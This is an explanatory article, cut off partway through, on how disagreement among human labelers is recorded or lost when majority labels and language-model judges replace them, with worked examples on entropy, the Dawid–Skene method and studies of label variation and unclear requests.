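# What Is Lost When Model Judges Replace Human Labelers Who Disagree

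## What are label distributions, model judges and clarifying questions?

A label is a recorded judgment about a piece of data, for example that a comment is offensive or that one answer is better than another. Developers of language models need many labels to train and test their models. The people who supply them are called labelers, annotators or raters. Because any one labeler can make a mistake, researchers often show the same item to several. Labelers frequently disagree, and researchers have traditionally handled this by keeping the most common label for each item, known as the majority label. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on labeler disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) trace this practice to the assumption that every item has a single true label. That assumption can fail because a crowd outvotes the few real experts, or because the item has more than one valid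 interpretation.

A label distribution records the share of labelers who chose each label. A model judge is a language model that does the labeler's work, and it normally gives a single label instead of a distribution. A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks before answering, to find out what the user wants. The three are related because labelers sometimes disagree over an unclear request, and their disagreement may be the only sign in the data that the request was unclear.

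### One request, ten votes

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) use the question "Is coffee good for you?" as an example in *Contextualized Evaluations*. They point out that an answer about antioxidants and mental alertness would be unacceptable to users with certain health conditions. Suppose an assistant writes two answers to this question. Answer A is short and upbeat: a few cups a day are fine for most adults, and coffee sharpens attention. Answer B starts with the exceptions, such as high blood pressure and poor sleep. Ten labelers see the question and both answers, and each picks the better one. Seven pick A and three pick B, so the majority label is A.

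The developer can now use that label, along with many thousands of others, to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the winner of each pair tends to get the higher score, and the developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score well. (Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs, using a method called direct preference optimization, or DPO.) The developer can also use the label to test the assistant. The label then counts as one win for the version of the assistant that wrote A, and the developer calculates a win rate from such wins across a benchmark, a standard set of test requests. In both uses, the coffee pair has the same weight as a pair on which all ten labelers agreed.

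How much of the vote survives depends on what the developer stores.

| Stored form | The coffee pair | What nobody can recover from it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A | Whether the vote was 10–0 or 6–4, or whether anyone preferred B |
| Label distribution | A 70%, B 30% | Who preferred B, and whether the same people also dissent on other items |
| Separate labels with labeler identities | Labeler 1: A; labeler 2: B; and so on to labeler 10 | Why each labeler chose as they did |

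A developer with the separate labels can always compute the distribution, and from the distribution the majority label, but can't work backward from the majority label to the distribution or from the distribution to the separate labels. For example, if the three people who chose B all have high blood pressure, the developer could find this out only from the separate labels, and only if the developer had also recorded something about the labelers' health. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 review in which only a few of the datasets with separate labels had any information about the labelers, although more have appeared since.

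Entropy puts the dividedness of a vote into one number. It measures how uncertain you would be about the choice of one labeler picked at random from the group. The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of labelers who chose option i, and an option that nobody chose adds nothing. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. For two options:

- 10–0: H = −1 × log₂ 1 = 0 bits
- 7–3: H = −0.7 × log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 × log₂ 0.3 = 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits
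- 5–5: H = −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 bit

Measured by entropy, a 7–3 vote is close to an even split, though it gets the same majority label as a unanimous vote for the same option. Entropy also omits information, since it is the same whether A or B has the seven votes and doesn't show the labelers' reasons.

A label distribution from a handful of people is also only a rough estimate of how the wider population would answer. If the population were split evenly between two answers, ten random labelers would still split 7–3 or more lopsidedly about a third of the time. Many studies use fewer than ten labelers; Malaviya and colleagues had three people judge each example. A majority label is a rough estimate too, though this is less visible. If the population prefers A to B by 70 to 30, a majority of three random labelers will choose B in about 22% of cases.

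### What a model judge receives and returns

A developer who uses a model judge sends it a prompt containing the request, one or more answers, and the criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical templates. In scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns reasoning plus a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and picks the better one. A variant adds a reference answer, which helps with factual tasks where the judge may lack the relevant knowledge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also mentions listwise judging, in which the judge assesses a list of answers together.

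A model judge's output can be narrow. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its judge. The prompt tells the model to determine which of two responses better satisfies the user's intent, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and, where applicable, creativity, and then to return the winner, A or B. The model can't report a tie, a degree of confidence, or that the answer depends on who is asking, so its verdict on a close call looks the same as its verdict on an obvious one. For the coffee pair, the request leaves the user's intent open, and the judge has to decide alone what the user meant.

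Other set-ups allow judges to give more than a choice between two answers. Malaviya and colleagues let their model judges declare a tie and had them write a justification. A score from 1 to 10 is also more detailed than a two-way choice, but it is still one number, so a 6 could mean that everybody finds an answer mediocre, or that most people like it and a few find it harmful.

### Where judges stand in for people

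In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences. Fewer than 1% of the papers used a model judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked the judge against people.

Benchmarks for open-ended answers have moved the same way, largely because of cost. According to *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), the dominant method in medicine is for physicians to write weighted criteria once and for a model judge to apply them to every answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as its main judge, which marks each answer against 30 yes-or-no criteria written for that case. People still influence the grading by writing the criteria beforehand, but nobody votes on the answers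 themselves.

In training, judges now produce the preference data that labelers used to supply. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of Japanese and English models did this. For each request, they sampled four answers from their own model. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored most of the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and a smaller set of safety-related answers from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. For the helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap between the two scores was at least 2. This gave more than 154,000 pairs for the smaller of two models. The gap rule removes pairs that are close calls for the judge, but not pairs on which people would split evenly while the judge strongly favors one side.

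*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a more direct use of a model judge, whose scores serve as the reward in training the assistant on open-ended chat requests. The judge, by default the open model Qwen3 32B, scores each answer between 0 and 1 without a reference answer. It replaces both the labelers and the reward model.

Replacing human labelers with models saves a lot of money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on human and model-generated preference data at equal dollar budgets. Model-generated data produced high win rates for as little as $200 to $400. On helpfulness, human data caught up only at budgets roughly a hundred times larger, and on summarization it did not catch up at any budget they tested. Win rates don't measure whose preferences were lost, but the savings give developers a reason to switch.

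Model judges also monitor systems already in use. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta scores conversations between customers and businesses' AI agents. Each judge checks one property, such as whether the agent made something up, and returns yes or no with its reasoning. Fixed rules then combine the verdicts into one of seven outcomes. A human reviewer independently labels a sample of conversations, and where the reviewer and judge disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and decides. These checks showed that after more than a year in production, the judges detected failures of the agent's own abilities no better than chance (their true-positive rate minus their false-positive rate was −0.022). In the last reported audit, that difference was 0.550. Meta treats disagreement as useful because it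 can lead to a corrected label, a clearer guideline or a better judge, but each conversation still ends up with one final label.

People still do this kind of work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 deployed agents between July and October 2025, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, with model judges as a supplement.

### Four causes of a split vote

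The three votes for answer B could have come about in several ways, and the count would be the same in each case. There is an old dispute over how much of labelers' disagreement is error and how much is information, and following it requires distinguishing four things.

An underspecified request omits something that a good answer depends on. The coffee question leaves out the user's health and the amount of coffee. A labeler who pictures a user with high blood pressure picks B, and one who pictures a healthy user picks A. One more sentence from the user might lead them to agree. Malaviya and colleagues tested what happens to judgments when evaluators get such details.

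An ambiguous request is an underspecified request with two or more distinct readings. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) also require that the readings lead to different answers. "What is a transformer?" is a clear example because the user may mean the electrical device or the type of neural network. The coffee question is also mildly ambiguous, since "you" can mean people in general or this particular user. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include questions that merely lack the context to settle their meaning.

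Labelers can differ in taste even when the request is perfectly clear. If the user adds that she is thirty, healthy and drinks two cups of coffee a day, one labeler may still prefer the brisk answer and another the careful one, and they can't settle the disagreement with facts about coffee. The assistant could ask the user which style she prefers, which may be why Malaviya and colleagues put subjective requests on the same scale of underspecification as incomplete ones.

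A labeling mistake is a vote that the labeler would take back, such as a click on the wrong button or a hasty reading that missed the line about blood pressure. Asking the same person twice is one way to look for mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues from 2025 in which labelers answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of them had made mistakes, but others were probably torn between two defensible labels, so the figure is better read as an upper limit on mistakes than as an estimate.

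Malaviya and colleagues drew 3,580 requests from five common benchmarks and had GPT-4o sort them into types, with more than one type allowed per request. About 76% were open-ended, meaning that many detailed answers would do. About 19% were subjective, 18% lacked essential information, and only 2% were ambiguous in the strict sense of having a double meaning. These percentages reflect the judgments of a single model.

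### Three replies to an unclear request

An assistant that receives an unclear request can guess one reading, cover several, or ask.

Answer A is a guess that assumes a healthy adult without saying so. It is short and usually fine, but when the guess is wrong, the user may have no way to notice. Saparina and Lapata write that language models often choose one reading without telling the user.

An answer that covers several readings might be "For most adults, yes in moderation; with high blood pressure, check with your doctor first." OpenAI (2025) prefers this to guessing in one example from its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A user gets dizzy on standing up and wants to know what is wrong. The model should explain that there are many possible causes, name the typical one and describe when to see a doctor, rather than give a flat diagnosis. (That section is about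 caution with medical advice and only incidentally about unclear requests.) Covering several readings makes answers longer, and in some tasks the readings do not fit into one answer. Saparina and Lapata give the database request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, and each reading needs a different query. They train a model to list up to five readings, each with its own answer. The training requires only requests with several valid answers on record, and they note that such records arise naturally when labelers disagree. A dataset that keeps only the majority label for each request would not contain them.

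An assistant can ask a clarifying question before answering. For the coffee request, Malaviya and colleagues give the example "Do you have hypertension?" They consider such a question good if it is important enough to deserve a reply and the reply changes what the best answer is. Asking adds a round of conversation, which a user who wanted a quick general fact may resent. Saparina and Lapata otherwise try to avoid that extra round, but they allow that asking may be better when a request has more readings than an assistant can sensibly list. *Knowing but Not Showing* reports that language models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

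## Is disagreement between labelers error or information?

If the three people who preferred answer B about coffee had misread it, dropping their votes would improve the data, and a model judge that returned only A would lose nothing useful. If they had good reasons, dropping their votes would discard something true about the request. Researchers have taken both views of labelers' disagreement. In the older view, every item has one true label, which labelers measure imperfectly. In the newer view, an item can have several right labels, and a dataset should record the split.

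### Estimating a single true label

The older view got its standard mathematical form from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in patients' records when nobody has the true answers to check against. The difficulty is circular. Anyone who knew the true answers could count each observer's mistakes, and anyone who knew how often each observer errs could work out the most likely true answers. Dawid and Skene improve the two estimates in turn, using a procedure called expectation-maximization, or EM. For labelers it goes as follows:

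1. Guess the true label of each item, for example from the shares of the vote.
2. Treating those guesses as correct, estimate how common each true label is, and fill in a confusion matrix for each labeler. This is a table of how often the labeler gives each label when the true label is, say, "offensive".
3. Use the matrices to recompute the probability of each possible true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

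The formula for step 3 is

pᵢ(k) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, yᵢ₁) × C₂(k, yᵢ₂) × …

Here pᵢ(k) is the probability that item i has the true label k, and πₖ is the share of all items with that true label. The label that labeler 1 gave item i is yᵢ₁, and C₁(k, yᵢ₁) is the probability that this labeler gives that label when the true label is k. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose three labelers judge whether a comment is offensive, and that offensive and harmless comments are equally common. The first two labelers are currently estimated to be right 60% of the time, and the third 90%. The first two call the comment offensive and the third calls it harmless. "Offensive" then gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018, and "harmless" gets 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 gives an 80% probability that the comment is harmless, so the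 one reliable labeler outweighs the majority. In the next round of estimates, the comment counts as 0.8 of a mistake for each of the first two labelers and 0.2 of a mistake for the third.

The method works well where a true answer exists apart from anyone's vote. *BayesPath* (2026) applies an adapted version to an AI system that reads microscope slides of human tissue. The system voted repeatedly on which organ each slide came from, and EM recovered its main mistakes, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without being given the right answers. With very few labelers, it is hard to tell from the votes alone who is right. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026), which combines the labels of two language models, therefore starts the procedure from 400 human labels.

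The method misleads when an item has no single true label, because it assigns one anyway. If each labeler in the 7–3 vote on coffee is right 70% of the time, and either answer is equally likely to be better before the vote, the formula gives a 97% probability that A is better, even if the vote reflects a real division of opinion. Xu and Jurgens write that in models of this kind, disagreement reflects the unreliability of the labelers and never the ambiguity of the item.

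The formula also multiplies the labelers' probabilities, which is valid only if their answers are independent once the true label is fixed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and a simplification that has proved very useful. The assumption fails when labelers share a point of view. If the three who chose B all have high blood pressure, they will probably be in the minority together on other health questions too, so their estimated accuracy will fall and their votes will count for less.

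### Several right labels

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued against the assumption of a single truth with examples from their own labeling work, in which people marked how two terms in a medical sentence were related. One sentence reported that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of nephrogenic systemic fibrosis. Some labelers chose "cause" and others "side effect", and most experts could not tell which relation the sentence expressed. Another sentence mentioned that the military had used DDT against the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were scarce. Labelers disagreed on whether it expressed a relation between antibiotics and typhus, since a careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat the disease but the sentence never says so. Labelers all agreed when a sentence plainly called antibiotics the first-line treatment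 for typhus.

Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement "is not noise but signal". It can reveal a vague sentence, a badly chosen set of labels, or a careless worker, whom they identify as someone who keeps disagreeing with the crowd and doesn't agree with any other worker. One of the seven "myths" of labeling they listed is that more detailed guidelines help. Under one set of guidelines, labelers had to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to get away from the capital counted as placing her in the capital. Rules like this raise agreement by making people choose labels they may not believe in. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* later compared the approach of measuring disagreement with majority voting on several tasks, from identifying medical relations to interpreting sounds, and found that measuring disagreement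 was essential for good labels.

Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes further than their evidence, since that evidence depends on some labels being wrong. They report an average accuracy of 0.81 for the crowd and 0.79 for medical experts, and they fault the experts for marking relations that they knew to be true but that the sentence did not express.

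Later researchers mostly adopted a more modest claim, that some items have more than one defensible label. Barbara Plank named this "human label variation" in 2022. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses her term for different labels given for valid reasons and reserves "error" for labels given for invalid ones. A single item can receive both.

Perspectivism turns the idea into a recommendation for how to build datasets and models. Xu and Jurgens credit Cabitza and colleagues with formalizing it in 2023. In the weaker form, developers collect several judgments per item and look at where they differ, but may merge them before training. In the stronger form, developers keep the judgments separate through training and testing, for instance by training on soft labels, and never score a model against one merged answer. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research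 on labeling from 2020 to 2025, similarly argue that treating disagreement as noise is a fallacy that leads into a "consensus trap".

The best argument for perspectivism comes from cases where the minority knows more. Xu and Jurgens cite work from 2019 in which members of a community labeled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. If the academics are in the majority, voting discards what the community members know, and the Dawid–Skene method may rate them as poor labelers. But a developer who keeps every judgment also keeps every accidental wrong answer, so whether this is worth doing depends on how many of the minority votes are mistakes.

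### Do splits last when more people vote?

Random mistakes should matter less as votes accumulate. Researchers have tested this mostly on natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether, given a premise, a hypothesis is true (entailment), false (contradiction), or neither (neutral).

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and showed each pair to 50 people online. Each person moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. The researchers removed 14 people whose ratings barely correlated with anyone else's and 37 who had rated too few pairs, and rescaled the remaining ratings because people use sliders differently. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

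If a pair has one true answer and the rest is noise, its ratings should form a single bell curve, which would be wider for a hard pair. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single curve to each pair and, separately, a mixture of as many curves as were needed to fit the data. They then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. Where the predictions differed, the mixture usually did better, so the extra peaks were not due to chance in who answered. In 20% of the pairs, a second peak carried more than a fifth of the weight. In one such pair, the answer depended on whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. Most pairs did have a consensus, so the older view that disagreement is noise fits most of this data.

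Raters who saw more context disagreed more in a test by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, which counts against the objection that raters disagree because they lack context and fill the gaps in different ways. The researchers made hypotheses by swapping one word in a Wikipedia sentence. Some raters saw only the two words, some the two sentences, and some the whole paragraph around the premise. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer text is more tiring to read, which could raise the variance by itself, and the researchers call this part of the study exploratory. But tiredness should scatter the ratings, not gather them around two peaks, and the evidence for separate peaks was stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for single words. The researchers suspect that people fall back on the same default meanings when they see only words,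 and that a paragraph gives them more to interpret. The paragraphs were whatever surrounded the sentence on Wikipedia, so context may still help when it supplies a fact that labelers would otherwise have to guess, as when a coffee drinker mentions her blood pressure.

ChaosNLI, the dataset introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. About two thirds of the items come from two inference datasets, SNLI and MNLI, and were chosen because the original five labelers had split 3–2. The rest are the whole development set of αNLI, a task in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for a short story. Careless labelers are a serious threat to a study of disagreement, because researchers can't use agreement to measure the quality of the labels. Nie and colleagues therefore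 tested people on items with near-unanimous answers, before they started and secretly while they worked, and blocked those who scored below 75%.

With 100 votes, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items, 32% of the MNLI items and 11% of the αNLI items (which had only one label before). Two items show why each view of disagreement is partly right. Three of the original five labelers thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 in the larger crowd thought that this didn't follow, so the original split was mostly an accident of a small sample. Three of five had also thought that a person gliding under a huge parachute was falling to safety, but the larger crowd split 50–50, so more votes made the division clearer.

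To check that the splits were repeatable, Nie and colleagues took 200 items from each of the three sets and collected another 100 labels per item from entirely different people. They compared the two groups' labels using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The average distance was between 0.04 and 0.07, whereas a distribution that gave every label an equal share was 0.30 to 0.38 away from the first group's. The two groups therefore divided in nearly the same proportions, which random carelessness couldn't produce.

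A repeatable split can still come from a mistake that many people make. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) deals with phrases like "began the book", in which the reader has to supply the missing action. Labelers disagreed here too, but typically only one label was correct. They disagreed because they had trouble imagining a scenario other than the first that came to mind. Researchers can't distinguish this case from the parachute example by counting votes, however many they collect, so they need to know the labelers' reasons.

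### Asking labelers to judge their own reasons

Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected reasons for the labels on 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. Four labelers, made up of master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, gave each item one or more labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. This produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. At least a month later, the same four people reviewed all the pairs for each item, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if none of the people who gave it judged that their own explanation made sense.

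One premise stated that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the hypothesis was that they can cost as much as $5. Two labelers chose "neutral" because the premise gives no upper limit, and everyone accepted this in the second round. One labeler chose "entailment", but all four, including that labeler, later rejected the explanation. The labeler who chose "contradiction" wrote that the premise mentions 5 or 6 cents and not $5, then took this back. That label therefore counts as an error under the definition, even though two of the other three labelers found the explanation convincing.

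The share of errors depends on what one counts and who judges. In the last column of the table, a pair is rejected if fewer than two of the other three labelers approved it.

| Unit | Total | Rejected by the author | Rejected by the peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of label and explanation | 1,933 | 11.4% | 17.2% |
| Distinct labels, counted once per item | 878 | 14.7% | 26.9% |
| Items with at least one rejected pair | 500 | 37.6% | 51.6% |

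About one label in seven was an error by the study's definition. Removing these labels reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, or to 1.28 when peers judged which labels were errors. Mistakes explain a good part of the disagreement, but many items still had more than one label even under the peers' stricter judgment.

These percentages don't carry over to ordinary datasets, because every item came from a pool that Nie and colleagues had chosen for its split votes. Labelers can also misjudge their own work, either by stubbornly approving a bad explanation or, as perhaps happened with the preprints, by giving up a defensible one after reading the others. But with self-judgment, nobody loses a label merely by being outnumbered.

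The second round matters because plausible explanations are easy to produce, so an explanation by itself is weak evidence that a label is valid, whether a person or a model wrote it. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) repeated the procedure with four language models in place of the labelers, and let the models decline when they could not reasonably justify a label. Three of the models still justified all three labels on every item, and the fourth justified nearly all. After the models scored their own explanations and the researchers discarded the low-scoring ones, the remaining labels were generally closer to the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 labelers.

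### Reasons and habits

Explanations also show that two people can agree about the text but label it differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the explanations in VariErr and a similar dataset, LiveNLI, into eight kinds of reasoning. In one example, two labelers both reasoned that the premise doesn't mention what the hypothesis asserts, but one chose "neutral" and the other "contradiction". They disagreed about where "neutral" ends, and a clearer definition of the labels might have settled it.

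Such cases seem to be common in LiveNLI. Hong and colleagues scored how similar four labelers' kinds of reasoning were on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.62 when all four gave the same label and 0.60 when they split two against two. The difference was larger in VariErr, at 0.76 versus 0.56, so labelers who disagreed on the label there more often had different reasons too.

Individual labelers also have habits. In VariErr, one person chose "neutral" nearly 60% of the time and another only 44%, on the same items. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested how stable such differences are by training a classifier to guess which of VariErr's four labelers had written a given label and explanation. They first removed as much of the item's content as they could. The classifier was right about 57% of the time from one response, compared with 25% for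 random guessing, and 96% of the time from the average of 50 responses by the same person.

This rules out the idea that labelers differ only by chance, but the older view already allows for stable differences. A confusion matrix records a labeler's habits, and Dawid and Skene would describe the person who favors "neutral" as a labeler with a consistent bias. The classifier may also have picked up partly on writing style, since the four labelers differed in, for example, the length of their explanations and their use of words such as "might". Stability alone doesn't show whether a habit reflects a point of view or a recurring mistake.

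### Asking the question in another way

The strongest evidence against treating disagreement as information about an item comes from changing the task. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) used 720 conversations from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic, each with two possible answers from a language model. The 33 labelers, all graduate students, worked in two formats. In one, they rated each answer separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers together, chose the better one or neither, and said whether it was a little or much better. For each conversation, the same two labelers gave judgments in both formats, at different times and with the items reshuffled.

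Overall agreement was about the same in both formats, at 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But people disagreed about different items in each format. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two labelers were at least three points apart, and the overlap between the two formats' ambiguous items was just 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous under every design, and that labeling difficulty depends more on the design than on the item.

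The design of the study makes these numbers hard to interpret. With only two labelers per item, an item can become ambiguous or stop being ambiguous because one person changes their mind. Preferences derived from a person's separate ratings matched that person's direct choice in only 60% of cases. Some of this mismatch must come from the format and some from people's ordinary inconsistency when they answer twice, but the study can't separate the two because no labeler did the same format twice. A version with many labelers per item and a repeat of each format would give a much better estimate.

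Even so, the result counts against Nie and colleagues' claim that how much labelers agree on an item is an intrinsic property of that item. Their two groups of labelers split in the same way, but both answered the same question in the same format and had to pick one label even when unsure. Xu and Jurgens hold that a text can be clear when a task is formulated one way and ambiguous when it is formulated another. This view fits both findings.

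The study doesn't show that the labelers who disagreed were wrong. Rating and comparing are different questions, and a person can have good reasons for both answers. Someone might give the short coffee answer a 4 for being useful and the careful one a 4 for being safe. She has to decide whether usefulness or safety matters more only when she compares the two, and another labeler may decide differently. Dsouza and Kovatchev also deliberately kept their instructions generic so that each labeler could interpret "quality" personally. A 7–3 vote therefore records how certain people answered a certain question about the item, and a developer can't safely use it to infer how they would have answered another one.

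## How much disagreement about assistants' answers comes from unclear requests?

Labelers who compare two answers from an assistant have to guess what the user wanted as well as judge the answers. To estimate how much disagreement comes from that guess, researchers have looked for the cause in pairs on which labelers disagreed, and have given evaluators the information missing from the request to see whether agreement increased.

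### Two datasets of individual votes

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for causes of disagreement in two existing datasets. The public versions had only merged labels, so the researchers obtained the individual votes from the datasets' creators.

The first dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 requests, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on reward models that uses it. Four people compared each pair, two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each person either called a tie or picked the better answer and said whether it was clearly or slightly better.

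The other dataset, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labelers each. The labelers rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5 instead of choosing a winner. Zhang and colleagues worked out preferences from these ratings, counting a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

NVIDIA removed much of the disagreement from the public version of *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). It kept only the three labelers who agreed most on each answer, removed people who consistently disagreed with others, and then dropped about 10% of the samples because their remaining ratings were still more than two points apart. In all, filtering removed about half of the ratings. Agreement on helpfulness, corrected for chance, rose from 0.465 to 0.791. Part of the rise may have come from clearer guidelines, which covered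 how to rate answers to unclear requests. Such a rule gets labelers to treat unclear requests alike without making the requests clearer. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that some differences between labelers reflect personal preferences rather than misunderstandings of the task.

Zhang and colleagues looked for diverging preferences in the unfiltered data. A pair of answers qualifies if at least one labeler prefers the first, at least one prefers the second, and at least one of these preferences is stronger than slight. Suppose four people compare the two answers about coffee, and three prefer A while one prefers B. The pair counts if any of them finds their choice clearly better, but not if all four preferences are slight. By this definition, preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

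These rates count a pair as a disagreement even if only one labeler dissented. If labelers picked the wrong answer by accident 5% of the time, about 19% of the pairs on which four people really agreed would have at least one dissenting vote. A stricter count, which includes only pairs where one labeler significantly preferred one answer and another significantly preferred the other, gives 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. This reverses the order of the two datasets, which fits Dsouza and Kovatchev's finding that disagreement depends heavily on whether people rate answers or compare them.

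### Ten causes of diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs per dataset. Three of them then each coded 50 new pairs per dataset to check how well they agreed. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": one answer describes itself as a server, the other opens a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
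| Verbosity | Whether gold or silver makes a better gift: 356 words or 53 | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two styles of hot pot: a numbered list or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | A recipe for beans in the style of "Jabberwocky": two different poems | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, for someone unsure what it is: a more or a less technical explanation | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically: one answer rejects the idea, the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
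| Capabilities | A garbled sum: one answer calls it impossible to evaluate, the other suggests a reading | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government: one answer refuses, the other helps | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | A question with a prejudiced premise: one answer gently qualifies it, the other rejects it | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A question about an algorithm in number theory: one answer proposes a method for finding primes instead | 14% | 24% |

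Unclear requests are a common cause of disagreement, but verbosity is about twice as common. If 20% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref have an underspecified task, that is about 8% of all its pairs. The equivalent figure for HelpSteer2 is about 5%. Two of the causes related to refusals are common in MultiPref and absent from HelpSteer2, probably because the datasets contain different kinds of requests. MultiPref includes requests from a dataset that Anthropic built to study harmful answers, while HelpSteer2 consists mostly of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

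The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset, so the average pair has about 1.6 causes of disagreement. Labelers might still have disagreed about the PostgreSQL pair after a clearer request if one of the answers was also much longer. Because the causes overlap, subtracting the other shares from 100% doesn't give the share of disagreement due to unclear requests alone.

The samples are also small. If 20% of 50 pairs have a cause, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%. With 100 pairs, the range would still be 13% to 29%. Agreement between coders was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match, and 0.68 and 0.62 when partial matches received credit. These scores are moderate, so another team could get noticeably different shares from the same pairs. Verbosity's lead is more reliable than any single percentage because it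 appears in both datasets.

A more basic difficulty is that Zhang and colleagues' coders had to infer labelers' reasons from the requests and answers, whereas Weber-Genzel and colleagues had labelers judge their own reasons. None of the ten causes is a slip by a labeler. The category for errors covers mistakes in the assistant's answers, which labelers may miss or take more or less seriously. The coders could probably find a plausible reason for almost any split, including one that began with a careless click. The coding therefore cannot establish the claim that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections rather than annotation errors."

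The category for underspecified tasks is also narrow, because it includes only pairs whose answers address different valid readings of the request. If both answers make the same guess about the user, the pair doesn't qualify, even if labelers disagree about whether the guess was sensible. The pair about Schrödinger's cat is classified under complexity, but the labelers may have disagreed because the request doesn't say how much physics the user knows.

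### Supplying the missing information

Malaviya and colleagues use a wider notion of an unclear request, which includes the user's expertise and the desired length, format and level of detail. Their study is the closest thing to a causal test. They started with the 3,580 benchmark requests that they had sorted into types, and created the missing context with language models:

1. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each decided whether a request needed more context. All three said yes for 1,881 requests.
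2. For each of these, one of the models supplied up to ten follow-up questions with plausible answers. For a request to plan five days in Switzerland, the questions included the budget, the preferred activities and whether the user was traveling alone.
3. The three models checked the questions, and the researchers kept only those that all three considered important, about nine per request.
4. GPT-4o picked one answer to each question, so that together they described one consistent user.

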